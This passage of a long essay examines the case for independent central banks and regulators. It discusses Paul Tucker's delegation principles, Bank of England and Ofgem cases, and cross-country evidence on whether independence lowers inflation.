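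The economic argument for independence can also weaken when the economy changes. In a 2017 exchange with Tucker, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers said that independence had rested on the danger of too much inflation, but the main problem had become too little. He added that central banks were doing more that resembled fiscal policy, such as influencing who could get credit. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because low interest rates annoyed savers, who vote in large numbers. He said investors would also have suspected a government that controlled the money supply of planning to inflate away its debts. Summers's premise about inflation no longer held by 2022, when British inflation passed 11 percent, but his point about credit still stands.

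### Taxing without a vote

Tucker's other argument for independent central banks comes from the separation of powers. He wrote in *Independent Fed America's Secret Superpower* (2024) that "the last person who should control the monetary levers is the president". A government that controls money can in effect tax and spend without the legislature's approval. Suppose it owes £1 trillion in fixed-rate bonds. If prices unexpectedly rise by 5 percent, the money it owes loses about £48 billion of its buying power, which is in effect a tax on bondholders that no legislature voted for. The government can also create money to pay for projects that the legislature refused to fund.

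The legal scholar Christine Desan finds the same concern in English history. Kings controlled the mint, so they could raise money without asking Parliament and weaken its most important check on them. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Fed, Congress, and the President*, Desan says Parliament created a national bank to take that power for itself. American legislatures did the same, first with colonial paper money and eventually with the Federal Reserve.

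The separation of powers argument rules out executive control of money, but it shows less clearly who should have control instead. A legislature could keep the power for itself or tie the currency to gold. Tucker doubts that voters would tolerate the swings in employment that a gold standard causes. To rule out control by a legislative committee, he still needs the commitment argument, because legislators face elections too and so have the same time-inconsistency problem. Each argument therefore covers a gap in the other.

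Together they give a better reason than the Fed's resemblance to an 18th-century bank for treating it differently from the Federal Trade Commission. A president who controls merger policy gains influence over companies but not a way to raise revenue. The reasoning does not clearly extend to the Fed's supervision of commercial banks. Desan thinks it does, because banks create most money by making loans, and supervision affects how much they lend. But many other policies affect bank lending, including the tax treatment of mortgages, and nobody thinks a central bank should run them all. Galle and Huq (2025) explore a different constitutional basis for the Fed's independence, in Congress's power to borrow and the need for lenders to trust the public debt.

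The argument also counts against Britain's arrangement, in which the Treasury sets the inflation target. A chancellor who wanted to erode the government's debts could raise the target without a vote in Parliament. On Tucker's reasoning, Parliament should have to approve the target.

### What to ask before delegating

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints Tucker's Principles for Delegation in full. The principles begin with seven tests that a task must pass, after wide public debate, before a legislature gives it to an independent body.

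The legislature must be able to specify the goal, for the sake of commitment as well as democracy. Central bankers do not earn more when inflation is on target, so they stick to an unpopular policy largely because they win respect for achieving the goal set in law. People cannot give or withhold that respect if the goal is too vague to tell whether it has been met. A related test is whether society gives faithful public service enough prestige for officials to care about it.

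For Tucker, delegating to an independent body is justified only if the public's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. He contrasts financial stability, which the public broadly wants, with environmental policy, on which it is deeply divided. Elected politicians must also have real trouble committing to a policy. The body's instruments must be likely to work, and there must be outside experts who can judge its performance. The legislature needs committees that can oversee the officials and, separately, judge whether the whole arrangement still makes sense.

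Finally, the body must not have to make big choices about distribution or values, or choices that shift political power. The word "big" matters because almost any regulation costs somebody money. Tucker does not think we can draw the line using theory, because what counts as political is itself a political question. This is one reason he wants a public debate first.

### How to design the body

A task that passes these tests still needs a well-designed institution. Tucker's rules for the mandate require an objective that legislators understand and can monitor. If there are several objectives, the law should rank them, so that officials pursue a lower one only when it does not endanger a higher one. The institution may not create crimes or impose ruinous fines, and its rules may not restrict people's freedom more than its purpose requires. Politicians may keep an override if the law spells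 it out and they use it in public.

The procedural rules spread power among several people. A committee of equals should decide by vote, its members should serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to appoint them all. A body with several missions should have a separate committee for each, and most members should sit on only one, so that the most newsworthy mission does not crowd out the rest.

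Voting also helps outsiders see where officials disagree, as Tucker explained to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee in March 2023 (*Bank of England*, 2023). Members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee often dissent, so members of Parliament can ask each of them why. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for dangers to the banking system, had not held a vote in its first ten years. Tucker had helped design it and regretted encouraging it to decide by consensus.

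The body should also publish operating principles that explain how it plans to use its discretion, and enough data for outsiders to check its forecasts and cost-benefit estimates. The last set of rules covers emergencies, during which central banks have gained most of their new powers.

### Three decisions

The four main tests give very different results for a policy rate, the purchase of corporate bonds and an energy price cap.

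| Test | Policy rate | Corporate bonds chosen on climate grounds | Energy price cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Yes, if the law or government sets a number | No, unless legislators define which firms qualify | Partly, because the regulator must balance several aims |
| Settled preferences | On low inflation, but not on how fast to restore it | No | On preventing overcharging, but not on who should pay |
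| Commitment problem | Strong | Strong for climate policy, but bond purchases do little to solve it | Strong for networks, weaker for energy suppliers |
| No big distributional choices | Disputed | Fails | Passes only if politicians decide who gets help |

Setting a policy rate comes closest to passing this test. It falls short because, as van 't Klooster pointed out, even an exact target leaves the bank to decide how many jobs to risk in returning to it quickly. John Vickers, a former chief economist of the Bank of England who gave evidence alongside Tucker, recalled that its committee discussed this question "quite a bit". The Treasury has since required the Bank to explain how long it expects a return to target to take and what it is trading off, which makes the choice more visible but still leaves it to the Bank. The Fed does worse on this test because Congress gave it jobs and prices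 as equal goals.

Buying corporate bonds is harder to defend. The Bank of England bought about £10 billion of them in 2016 and about as much again in 2020. In 2021 the government added the move to a net-zero economy to the Bank's remit, and the Bank announced that it would favor firms with better climate records. Vickers told the Lords that a central bank should not buy corporate bonds except in extreme circumstances. Tucker would accept a law that barred the Bank from buying the bonds of "brown" companies, but he did not want officials to choose the companies, because society had not agreed what to do about climate change.

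If a central bank must buy private bonds, Tucker wants it to cover as many sectors as possible and choose within them by formula. But a formula also favors some firms over others. The Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Green Central Banking* points out that firms with high emissions issue a disproportionate share of bonds, so a bank that buys in proportion to the market will support them disproportionately. *An environmental mandate* warned that even the Bank's climate-based method could benefit some carbon-intensive companies. Neither criticism refutes Tucker, since Parliament could choose the formula, but both show that officials cannot avoid the political choice by ignoring climate.

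Parliament was divided too. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023) concluded that the Bank's wider remit threatened its main objectives and asked the Treasury to cut the remit back. Labour's Lord Livermore disagreed when peers debated the report in May 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024), and his party took office two months later. Preferences about the remit may therefore change with the government, so they are not settled in Tucker's sense.

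The energy price cap falls between these cases. In 2018 Parliament told Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, to limit what suppliers could charge households that had not chosen a fixed deal. Ofgem sets the cap by adding up what it should cost to buy energy, use the networks and run a supply company, then allowing a small profit. It must put protecting these customers first, but must also consider competition, customers' incentive to switch supplier, and whether efficient suppliers can finance themselves. These aims conflict, because a lower cap protects people who never switch but gives everyone less reason to switch. Even so, this mandate is more precise than the American energy regulator's, which requires only that charges be "just and reasonable", a phrase Tucker uses as an example of vagueness.

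Energy suppliers own few power lines or pipes, so a government has less to gain by breaking its promises to them than by breaking its promises to network owners. But suppliers buy energy months ahead, and a minister who lowered the price cap after they had bought it could bankrupt them. This is a reason to protect the method of calculating the cap from sudden political changes.

The energy crisis of 2022 showed how experts and politicians can divide the work. Ofgem estimated what energy cost, and ministers decided how much of it taxpayers should bear. Under Ofgem's method, a typical household's annual bill would have risen in October from £1,971 to £3,549. The government left the calculation alone but used public money to hold the typical bill to about £2,500. The division is not always so clear. In April 2024 Ofgem itself spread certain costs more evenly, which saved households with prepayment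 meters about £49 a year and cost those paying by direct debit about £10. Few people would call a £10 transfer a big distributional choice, but Tucker's test sets no threshold for what counts as big.

### Mandates that leave too much open

Critics object that hardly any mandate is clear enough to pass Tucker's tests, and Tucker agrees. America's securities regulator, for example, must protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise capital, and no law ranks these aims. In BloombergQuint's *A Central Banker's Plea for Less Power* (2018), Tucker said that officials with several vague objectives end up "basically deciding high policy". He argues that legislatures should either write clearer mandates or give regulators less independence, and that American courts should strike down vague delegations to fully independent agencies.

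Two difficulties remain. Van 't Klooster argues that new choices always emerge, and a legislature that tried to settle them all in advance would lose the benefit of delegating. Legislators also have little reason to try, since a vague law lets them take credit for acting and blame the agency for the results. Tucker recognizes this incentive and is not optimistic about Congress. Published operating principles partly help, because they make officials' choices more predictable. But as Walsh warned, if the agency writes them, it is again choosing part of the standard by which others will judge it.

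Even sympathetic readers loosen Tucker's tests when they apply them. Money and Banking found that the Fed fell short on several, especially in its work on financial stability, where the law does not say how safe the system should be, but still considered the case for the Fed's independence compelling. Tucker presents the tests as necessary conditions, so strictly speaking a body that fails one should not be independent. In practice, the tests work better as a way to identify faults to repair.

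### Agreement or silence

Preferences can also look settled because people have stopped debating them. Once a central bank controls interest rates, parties stop campaigning on them and newspapers treat them as a technical subject. The lack of a movement for higher inflation may then be a result of delegation, in which case it cannot be evidence that delegation was justified.

Tucker's safeguards are public debate before delegation and the legislature's power to repeal the delegation afterward. He also gives some weight to Edmund Burke's view that an institution can earn legitimacy by lasting a long time. This argument is persuasive only where people could have changed the institution. The University of Antwerp's *The Monetary Interregnum* explains that amending the European Central Bank's mandate requires the approval of every member state. The mandate therefore fails this condition, and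 its survival is little evidence of what Europeans want.

The inflation that began in 2021 provided a better test, because people were talking about the subject again. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee reports a regular survey of public satisfaction with how the Bank of England sets interest rates to control inflation. Net satisfaction, the share satisfied minus the share dissatisfied, fell from more than 50 points early in the century to minus 21 in August 2023. The decline began in mid-2021, months before the Bank first raised rates, so mortgage costs cannot explain all of it. People seem to have been angry that the Bank had missed its goal, which suggests that they shared the goal.

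They may not have agreed on how much unemployment to accept to reach it, and the survey did not include that question. The committee recommended that Parliament review the Bank's remit, performance and operations every five years. Regular reviews would give people who disagree a chance to say so, and make any continued agreement better evidence of consent.

### Powers gained in a crisis

The most serious objection is that mandates expand in emergencies, when nobody has time to work through a checklist. The Bank of England began buying assets on a large scale in 2009 as a short-term measure. It bought more after the Brexit vote in 2016, and in 2020 it announced purchases roughly equal to the two earlier phases combined. Its balance sheet grew from about 5 percent of national income to almost 50 percent, without Parliament ever voting to create an institution of that size.

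Taxpayers are liable for any losses on these purchases under a contract between the Treasury and the Bank. The Lords committee has repeatedly asked to see the contract, but as of November 2023 the Treasury was still refusing to publish it. The Bank's governor said he saw nothing in it that would excite people. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with Tucker's rule that legislators must be able to monitor the arrangement as well as the officials.

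A review in Law & Liberty describes critics' charge that central bankers often exceed their legal authority in a crisis, and the view of Boettke, Salter and Smith that general rules should bind them. Tucker's rules are less rigid. If a measure is legal but nobody imagined it when the law was written, officials should consult elected politicians before using it. If a measure goes beyond the law, only politicians can extend the body's powers, and they must make clear whether it remains independent while using them. Tucker thinks the European Central Bank should have consulted politicians in this way during the euro crisis, when it began buying the bonds of governments in trouble. Such consultation is hard because the euro area has many governments and no single treasury, which is also why the bank had to act. In *How the European Central Bank and Other Independent Agencies Reveal a Gap*, Tucker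 acknowledges the tension between the bank's need for an unusually tight mandate and Europe's dependence on it as an emergency rescuer.

Consultation may add little restraint, because politicians facing a collapse are usually glad to let someone else act. Officials can also abandon a plan they are supposed to follow. Swiss officials had agreed with foreign regulators on how to wind down Credit Suisse if it failed. Tucker told the Lords that when the bank was failing in March 2023, they set the plan aside and improvised a takeover under emergency legislation.

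Officials sometimes limit their own power. After the 2008 crisis, Tucker recalls in *Monetary Independence and the Separation of Powers*, the Bank of England urged the government and Parliament to withhold some powers and put extra constraints on others, and it largely succeeded. He has not seen the same culture at the Fed. But a safeguard that depends on officials refusing power is weak, and Tucker's emergency rules have no automatic end date. Requiring legislators to renew each extraordinary measure after a year or two would stop it from becoming permanent without a vote, though it would not prevent a bad decision in a crisis.

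### Majone and Vibert

Other defenders of expert bodies set easier conditions. Majone, who sees the regulator as a trustee that refuses instructions, draws the main boundary between efficiency and redistribution. Experts may decide policies that can leave everyone better off, such as preventing a monopoly from overcharging, and they earn legitimacy through fair procedures and good results. A policy that takes from some to give to others needs a majority vote. Tucker draws a similar boundary but also wants evidence that the public has settled on the goal and a legislature able to monitor the regulator. Many more of Europe's regulators would meet Majone's conditions than Tucker's. But Majone's approach depends heavily on being able to separate efficiency from redistribution, which Ofgem could not do when it decided how to spread the cost of prepayment meters.

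In *The Rise of the Unelected* (2007), Frank Vibert bases his case for unelected bodies on knowledge rather than commitment. He argues that they form a new branch of government that gathers and tests facts, while elected politicians make the value judgments. Citizens then get information that no party has shaped to suit itself, and can use it to hold politicians to account. Vibert would judge these bodies mainly by how well they handle evidence, much as people judge courts by their procedures. Tucker rejects the idea of a new branch, at least for central banks, which in his view exist only as long as the legislature wants them to.

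Vibert's account fits the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses whether a pesticide is dangerous and leaves the decision to ban it to others. It also fits Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes forecasts but cannot change a tax. Because these bodies do not make policy, Tucker's tests barely apply to them. Majone's credibility argument does not explain them well either, because giving a scientific opinion does not involve making a promise.

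Interest rates are a harder case for Vibert, because setting them involves a value judgment as well as a forecast. Britain tried something close to his division of labor from 1993 to 1997, when the Bank of England published its own inflation forecasts and advised on interest rates, while the chancellor set them. Voters could see when the chancellor ignored the advice, as Clarke did. But bond yields fell when Brown made the Bank independent, which suggests that good public advice had not been enough to convince investors.

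## Whether independence lowers inflation and improves regulation

Investors in 1997 expected an independent Bank of England to keep inflation lower, and economists had already been comparing countries to see whether independent central banks did so. The best-known study, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), scored the central banks of sixteen rich countries for independence and compared the scores with average inflation between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Independence seemed to lower inflation with little effect on growth, unemployment or real interest rates, as the theory of inflation bias predicts.

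### Other explanations for low inflation

With only sixteen countries, almost anything else that Germany and Switzerland have in common could explain the pattern. Campillo and Miron (1997) therefore tested other possible causes in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, using data on 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. Among the eighteen richest, a typical difference in legal independence (one standard deviation) went with annual inflation about 1.2 percentage points lower. Controlling for trade, political instability, government debt, past inflation and other differences cut the estimate by more than half, and what remained could easily have been due to chance. In poorer countries, more independence went with higher inflation.

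Trade mattered more. Surprise inflation weakens the currency and makes imports more expensive, so policymakers are less tempted by it in a country that imports a lot. In the full sample, countries with an import share one standard deviation lower had inflation almost 8 points higher.

The result for rich countries is weaker than it looks, because eighteen countries are too few to separate the effects of nine possible causes. One of the nine, inflation between 1948 and 1972, may itself be partly a result of independence, since the Bundesbank was independent for most of that time. Controlling for this earlier inflation could hide some of the effect that Campillo and Miron were trying to measure.

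Posen (1995) argues in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that independence and low inflation instead have a common cause. Raising interest rates is unpopular, so a central bank can keep doing it only if some powerful group defends the bank. Posen argues that this group is usually the financial sector, which dislikes inflation and has close contact with officials. He built an index of how effectively the sector could oppose inflation in each country. A country scored higher if its banks could also deal in securities, its central bank did not supervise them, its government was federal, and few parties shared its legislature.

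Posen tested his index of financial opposition to inflation on 17 rich countries between 1950 and 1989, and then on a sample that added 15 developing countries with low or moderate inflation. The index predicted both central bank independence and inflation. Campillo and Miron report that independence no longer predicted inflation once Posen controlled for financial opposition. But when they tried his index on their own data, it explained little of the variation in inflation between countries. The index is also an indirect measure, because it records how banks and legislatures are organized rather than what bankers lobbied for.

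Public opinion could also be a common cause of independence and low inflation. In 1998, Bernd Hayo used European opinion surveys to show that people in countries with low inflation, such as Germany, reacted more strongly when prices rose. But they may have learned to do so from decades of low inflation, in which case the central bank helped create the public opinion that protects it.

Posen also pointed to a result that fits poorly with the commitment theory. If people believe a central bank's promise to lower inflation, inflation should fall with few job losses. Yet several studies, including one by Debelle and Fischer, found that disinflation led to at least as many job losses where the central bank was independent as where it was not. One possible reason is that people used to low inflation sign longer contracts, so wages take longer to adjust.

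### Law and practice

Japan is the standard counterexample to the early studies. Its central bank was among the least independent in law until a reform took effect in 1998, but inflation had already been low for years. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* argues that the bank had far more freedom in practice than its statute suggested, and that the Federal Reserve had less. It concludes that scores of legal independence predict inflation poorly. A single exception cannot establish that conclusion, but it shows that these scores may not capture how independent a bank is in practice.

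An alternative to measuring legal independence is to count how often central bank governors are replaced. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) used both measures for up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor were the better predictor of high inflation. But governments also fire governors because inflation is high, and a governor who does whatever the president wants may stay for decades. In his 2010 speech *When central banks buy bonds*, Posen said that the early research had "mistakenly emphasized legal forms and long lists of attributes".

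### Larger samples

Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, combined 59 studies in a meta-regression, which tests whether results vary with the data and methods used. They found that studies reporting an effect were more likely to be published, so the published average overstates the effect. After correcting for this publication bias, they still found that independence was associated with lower inflation. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the result for rich countries depended on the index of independence and the years studied. Iwasaki and Uegaki (2015), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies*, pooled 282 estimates and found the same association both in formerly communist countries and elsewhere.

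The effect seems to have faded in rich countries. *Central bank independence and inflation* (Kokoszczyński and Mackiewicz-Łyziak, 2019) covered 24 advanced and 27 other economies from 1992 to 2012, and found that independence reduced inflation only in the less advanced ones. In 2016, Ed Balls, the adviser who had argued for the Bank of England's independence, and two colleagues found that freedom to choose policy instruments had lowered inflation in advanced economies in the 1970s and 1980s but not later, and had made no difference in developing ones. The two studies differ on less advanced economies, but neither found a measurable effect in rich countries after about 1990. By then most rich countries had low inflation and were making their central banks independent, which left few differences to compare.

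In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Garriga and Rodriguez (2019) studied 118 developing countries over the period 1980 to 2013. They estimated that moving from low to high legal central bank independence lowers inflation by an average of 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on how democratic the country is. In a full democracy with a fixed exchange rate, for example, predicted inflation falls from 10.9 to 5.6 percent, compared with a fall from 9.3 to 8.5 percent in an autocracy.

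*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) explains why political institutions might matter so much. A central bank law can add little where courts, legislatures and elections already restrain politicians, because inflation there is usually low. If nothing restrains politicians, they will ignore the law. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995 and made controlling inflation the bank's only goal, but Robert Mugabe's government later produced one of the worst hyperinflations in history. The law should therefore help most in countries where politicians are only partly restrained.

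Data on 52 countries from 1972 to 2005 broadly supported this idea. Independence had no detectable effect where constraints on politicians were strong, and usually none where they were weak. In countries with moderate constraints that had reformed their central banks, independence was associated with a fall in inflation of about 24 percentage points, measured from the sample average of 58 percent. But a few hyperinflations had raised that average, and the median was only 8 percent. A 24-point drop from the median would mean falling prices, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

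Acemoglu and colleagues also found signs of what they call a seesaw effect, in which politicians who lose one way to reward supporters turn to another. In the middling group, government spending rose by about 1 percent of national income soon after the reform and by about 5 percent in the long run. Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991, and inflation fell. A few years later President Ernesto Samper, who was accused of taking drug money for his campaign, gave public employees large pay rises, which many Colombians saw as an attempt to stay in office.

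These results conflict less with Garriga and Rodriguez's than they seem to. Garriga and Rodriguez left out the rich democracies, which make up most of Acemoglu's group with strong constraints. Among the other countries, both studies find the clearest benefits where politicians face at least some limits.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Countries that decide to fight inflation usually adopt several policies at once. Argentina tied its currency to the dollar shortly before making its central bank independent in 1992, and inflation in Bolivia and Chile was falling before their reforms. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as correlations with a package of policies.

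The timing of the reforms is another problem, because most took place in the 1990s, when inflation fell across much of the world. Garriga and Rodriguez allow for world inflation and for differences between decades, but not for each separate year, so they may attribute part of a worldwide decline to the reforms. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* makes a similar criticism of early studies that mixed periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. Under a fixed rate, a country largely imports the inflation of the country whose currency it follows, however independent its own central bank is by law.

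Economists try to solve such problems with an instrument, a factor that raises the chance that a country will make its central bank independent but affects inflation in no other way. Garriga and Rodriguez used the average independence of other central banks in the region. Jung and colleagues used the same instrument with data on 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that reforms slowed the growth of the money supply relative to the economy and brought inflation closer to announced targets. The effects were clear in democracies but not in autocracies, and were larger where public debt exceeded 90 percent of national income.

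But the size of their estimate is hard to accept. A rise of one percentage point in a country's legal score supposedly cuts excess money growth by 21 percent after ten years. On Romelli's index, a country gains about one percentage point just by limiting the grounds for dismissing its governor. The instrument is also questionable, because neighboring countries share creditors, trade and advice from the International Monetary Fund, all of which can affect inflation directly.

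*The limits of central bank independence for inflation performance* used a different instrument, a country's level of democracy, and found instead that independence raised inflation in a sample of up to 147 economies between 1970 and 2012. The result came mainly from developing countries, and the paper attributes it to secretive central banks pursuing aims other than stable prices. This method works only if democracy affects inflation solely through the central bank. The paper defends this assumption by arguing that governments cannot create inflation unless the central bank lets them. But elected governments tax and borrow differently from dictatorships, and a central bank that is independent only in law may give in to pressure from either kind of government.

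### Measuring political pressure directly

Studying one country over time avoids comparisons between countries such as Germany and Spain. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, went through American presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials, nearly all with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 of these contacts and Bill Clinton had six. The Fed's legal status changed little over most of this period, so the data are better suited to measuring actual than formal independence.

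A president may also call the Fed's chair for advice during a recession, so contact is not proof of pressure. Drechsel therefore relies on an episode in which the motive is well documented. In the second half of 1971 Nixon, who was seeking re-election, was in contact with the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, 34 times and pressed him for lower interest rates. Drechsel uses a statistical model to find unexpected increases in contact that coincided with lower interest rates and rising prices, and assumes that political pressure was the main reason for the surge in late 1971.

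Drechsel estimates that pressing the Fed half as hard as Nixon did, for six months, raises prices by about 7 percent over the following decade, or roughly 0.7 points of extra inflation a year, without raising output or lowering unemployment. An ordinary interest rate cut does raise output. Drechsel thinks the effects differ because people can see political pressure. Newspapers report it, the public comes to expect more inflation, and wages and prices adjust, as in the Barro and Gordon model.

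The model counts only episodes in which prices rose at first, so that initial rise is an assumption rather than a finding. The size and persistence of the effect are findings, and simpler methods without this assumption also showed prices rising. Nixon's decision in 1971 to stop exchanging dollars for gold could also have raised prices. To check this, Drechsel estimated a general inflationary shock for that year without the data on contacts, and its effect on prices soon faded. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave results similar to those based on Nixon alone. Estimates of the amount of pressure in other decades are much less certain.

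Carola Binder studied political pressure on 118 central banks by reading analysts' regular reports from 2010 to 2018 and recording each mention of government pressure. Governments nearly always wanted looser policy, and pressure was associated with higher inflation. Inflation may itself explain part of that association, since analysts write more about a central bank when prices are already rising fast.

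### Turkey's governors

Turkey is the clearest recent case of a government taking control of interest rates. A 2001 law gave its central bank independence, and inflation fell from nearly 70 percent at the end of that year to below 10 percent by the end of 2004, helped by tight budgets and an International Monetary Fund program. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation. After Turkey adopted a presidential system in 2018, he could replace governors by decree, and he dismissed three in under two years.

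| Date | Event | Policy rate | Annual inflation | Lira per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Murat Çetinkaya dismissed | 24% | 16% | 5.6 |
| November 2020 | Murat Uysal dismissed | 10.25% | 12% | 8.5 |
| March 2021 | Naci Ağbal dismissed | 19% | 16% | 7.2 |
| October 2022 | Inflation reaches its peak | 10.5% | 86% | 18.6 |
| May 2023 | Erdoğan re-elected | 8.5% | 40% | 20.7 |
| May 2024 | Second peak, after large rate rises | 50% | 75% | 32 |
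| December 2024 | Rates still high | 47.5% | 44% | 35 |

Ağbal's dismissal comes close to an experiment, because little else had happened to explain the lira's fall afterwards. He had raised the policy rate by two points on a Thursday, Erdoğan fired him that weekend, and the lira fell by as much as 15 percent when markets reopened. His successor began cutting rates in September 2021, and by December inflation had reached 36 percent, two months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. Refet Gürkaynak, Burçin Kısacıkoğlu and Sang Seok Lee concluded that standard economic theory explained the outcome well.

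Turkey's economy grew by more than 11 percent in 2021 and about 5 percent in 2022. Some of this was recovery from the pandemic, but low interest rates probably helped. Drechsel's finding that political pressure brings no gain in output may therefore not hold everywhere. Employers and borrowers gained, while savers and people on fixed incomes lost heavily. After the 2023 election, Erdoğan appointed officials who raised rates to 50 percent. Inflation fell slowly, perhaps because Erdoğan had changed policy before and could do so again.

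### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Independent central banks also missed their inflation targets by wide margins. American consumer prices rose by 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022, and euro area prices by 10.6 percent in the year to October. The Fed kept its policy rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was already above 7 percent, and the European Central Bank did not raise rates until July. No politician forced them to delay. They waited because their forecasts treated the price rises as temporary, an error that independence does not prevent.

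Much of the inflation would have occurred anyway. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard estimated in 2023 that energy and food prices and shortages of goods caused most of the initial rise in the United States, and that an overheated labor market became more important later. Central bank independence explains little of the difference in inflation between euro countries, which share a central bank and an interest rate. In August 2022, inflation was about 25 percent in Estonia and below 7 percent in France. Inflation also peaked at a lower rate in Australia, whose central bank scores poorly on legal independence, than in the United States, Britain or the euro area.

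Independent central banks' later response is better evidence in their favor. The Fed raised its rate by more than five points in sixteen months, and the European Central Bank raised its rate by four and a half in just over a year. Professional forecasters still expected long-run inflation near 2 percent in the euro area. By the end of 2023, inflation was down to 3.4 percent in the United States and 2.9 percent in the euro area, and unemployment had hardly risen. By contrast, the inflation of the 1970s lasted about a decade.

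But falling energy prices also helped lower inflation, and elected governments might have raised interest rates too, because voters were furious about prices. The comparison with Turkey suggests that a government can make an inflation shock much worse by refusing to raise rates. Few other governments refused, so we can't tell from these years how often politicians would have made that mistake if they had controlled interest rates.

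### Do independent regulators decide better?

Central banks can all be compared on inflation, but regulators have different aims, and no single number shows whether a merger decision was right. For a 2018 study of national competition authorities, Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty used ratings from *Global Competition Review*, a trade journal that surveys lawyers and economists who deal with the authorities. Authorities with more formal independence from politicians received higher ratings, while formal accountability had no clear effect. However, the ratings are informed opinions, and competition lawyers may think well of an authority partly because it is independent.

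Investment is easier to measure. John Cubbin and Jon Stern studied electricity in 28 developing countries between 1980 and 2001. They scored each country on whether it had a regulatory law and whether its regulator was outside the ministry, was funded by license fees instead of the government's budget, and could pay staff more than civil servants. Countries with higher scores built more generating capacity per person, and the benefit kept growing for more than ten years. Carlo Cambini and Laura Rondi found that large European utilities also invested more once their country had an independent regulator. Both results fit the theory that investors fear a government will cut prices after they have invested.

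For telephones, the benefit of an independent regulator seems to depend on privatization. Scott Wallsten compared 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997 and found that selling the telephone company did little by itself to increase the number of lines, but that the number tended to grow when a separate regulator accompanied the sale. Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman tested for a conflict of interest in the European Union, where some governments still owned shares in the old telephone company. Between 1997 and 2003, rivals paid more to connect to its network where the state owned a larger stake, but a more independent regulator reduced the difference.

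More investment isn't always good for customers, who eventually pay for it. Bernardo Bortolotti and colleagues studied more than ninety European utilities and found that private ones borrowed more when an independent regulator set their prices. Firms with more debt then obtained higher prices, perhaps because regulators did not want to push them into bankruptcy. As in the studies of central banks, the effect of independence is hard to isolate, because governments often created regulators while selling companies and opening markets to competition. Cubbin and Stern allowed for privatization and competition, but no study could assign independent regulators at random.

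### What each position can claim

Supporters of commitment have good evidence that political control of interest rates is dangerous when politicians want low rates and little else restrains them. They have much less evidence that a rich democracy with low inflation would lower it further by strengthening its central bank's legal independence. Weakening the law may also do little immediate harm in such a country, but if a government weakens it in order to control interest rates, what the government does next will matter more than the central bank's score for legal independence.

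Critics who want voters to have more say can fairly reply that average inflation and unemployment do not show who lost a job when rates rose. The finding that independence does not reduce the economic losses from disinflation also supports their case. But they cannot assume that elected politicians would have given workers more jobs in the long run. Drechsel's estimates suggest that Nixon's pressure did not, and the Turkish boom came with inflation that wiped out savings.

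The evidence against executive control is much stronger for interest rates than for regulation. Drechsel linked presidents' contacts with the Fed to inflation, but nobody has similarly linked their contacts with a trade commission to bad decisions. The studies of utilities support giving regulators some protection from ministers, especially where the state owns a competitor, but they offer little evidence on whether a president should be able to fire a commissioner who reviews mergers.

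Tucker's view that independence needs the right political conditions fits the results from developing countries, where central bank laws help most when politicians already face some limits. But his specific conditions remain unproven, because researchers have scored central banks on how long governors serve and who can dismiss them, but have not compared bodies that meet his conditions with those that do not.

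## Whether independent bodies are held to account in practice

Tucker's conditions assume that someone outside an independent body can tell whether it is doing its job and act if it isn't. Legislatures try to ensure this with safeguards such as mandates, hearings and court review. In practice, overseers are fairly good at catching a missed target, a missing explanation or a conflict of interest. They are much worse at judging whether an expert decision was good, because most of what they know about it comes from the body that made it.

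### A target and a letter

Britain's inflation target is unusually easy for outsiders to check. The Treasury sets the target and the Office for National Statistics measures inflation, so the Bank of England can't avoid writing its open letter to the chancellor by redefining the target or disputing the data.

Mervyn King, then the governor, wrote the first letter in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1 percent, and had written more than a dozen by early 2012. In the later ones he blamed the long overshoot mainly on a higher sales tax, more expensive energy and a weaker pound. George Osborne, the chancellor from 2010, accepted this explanation every time. Andrew Bailey, a later governor, wrote more letters during the inflation that began in 2021. Successive chancellors replied by restating their support for the target and the Bank's independence, and no governor has lost the job for missing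 the target.

The chancellors had little reason to be harsh with the Bank. Osborne had raised the sales tax himself, low interest rates softened the effect of his spending cuts, and a public quarrel with the governor might have alarmed investors. Outsiders could check the effect of the tax against official statistics, but had no similar way to check the Bank's view of the job losses that a faster return to target would cause.

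New Zealand's 1989 law carried a harsher penalty, but it didn't lead to a dismissal either. When inflation rose above the agreed range of 0 to 2 percent in the mid-1990s, the central bank's board reviewed Governor Don Brash's performance, and he kept his job. Firing a governor for inflation caused by an oil shock would be unfair, so somebody with expertise has to decide how much of a miss was the governor's fault.

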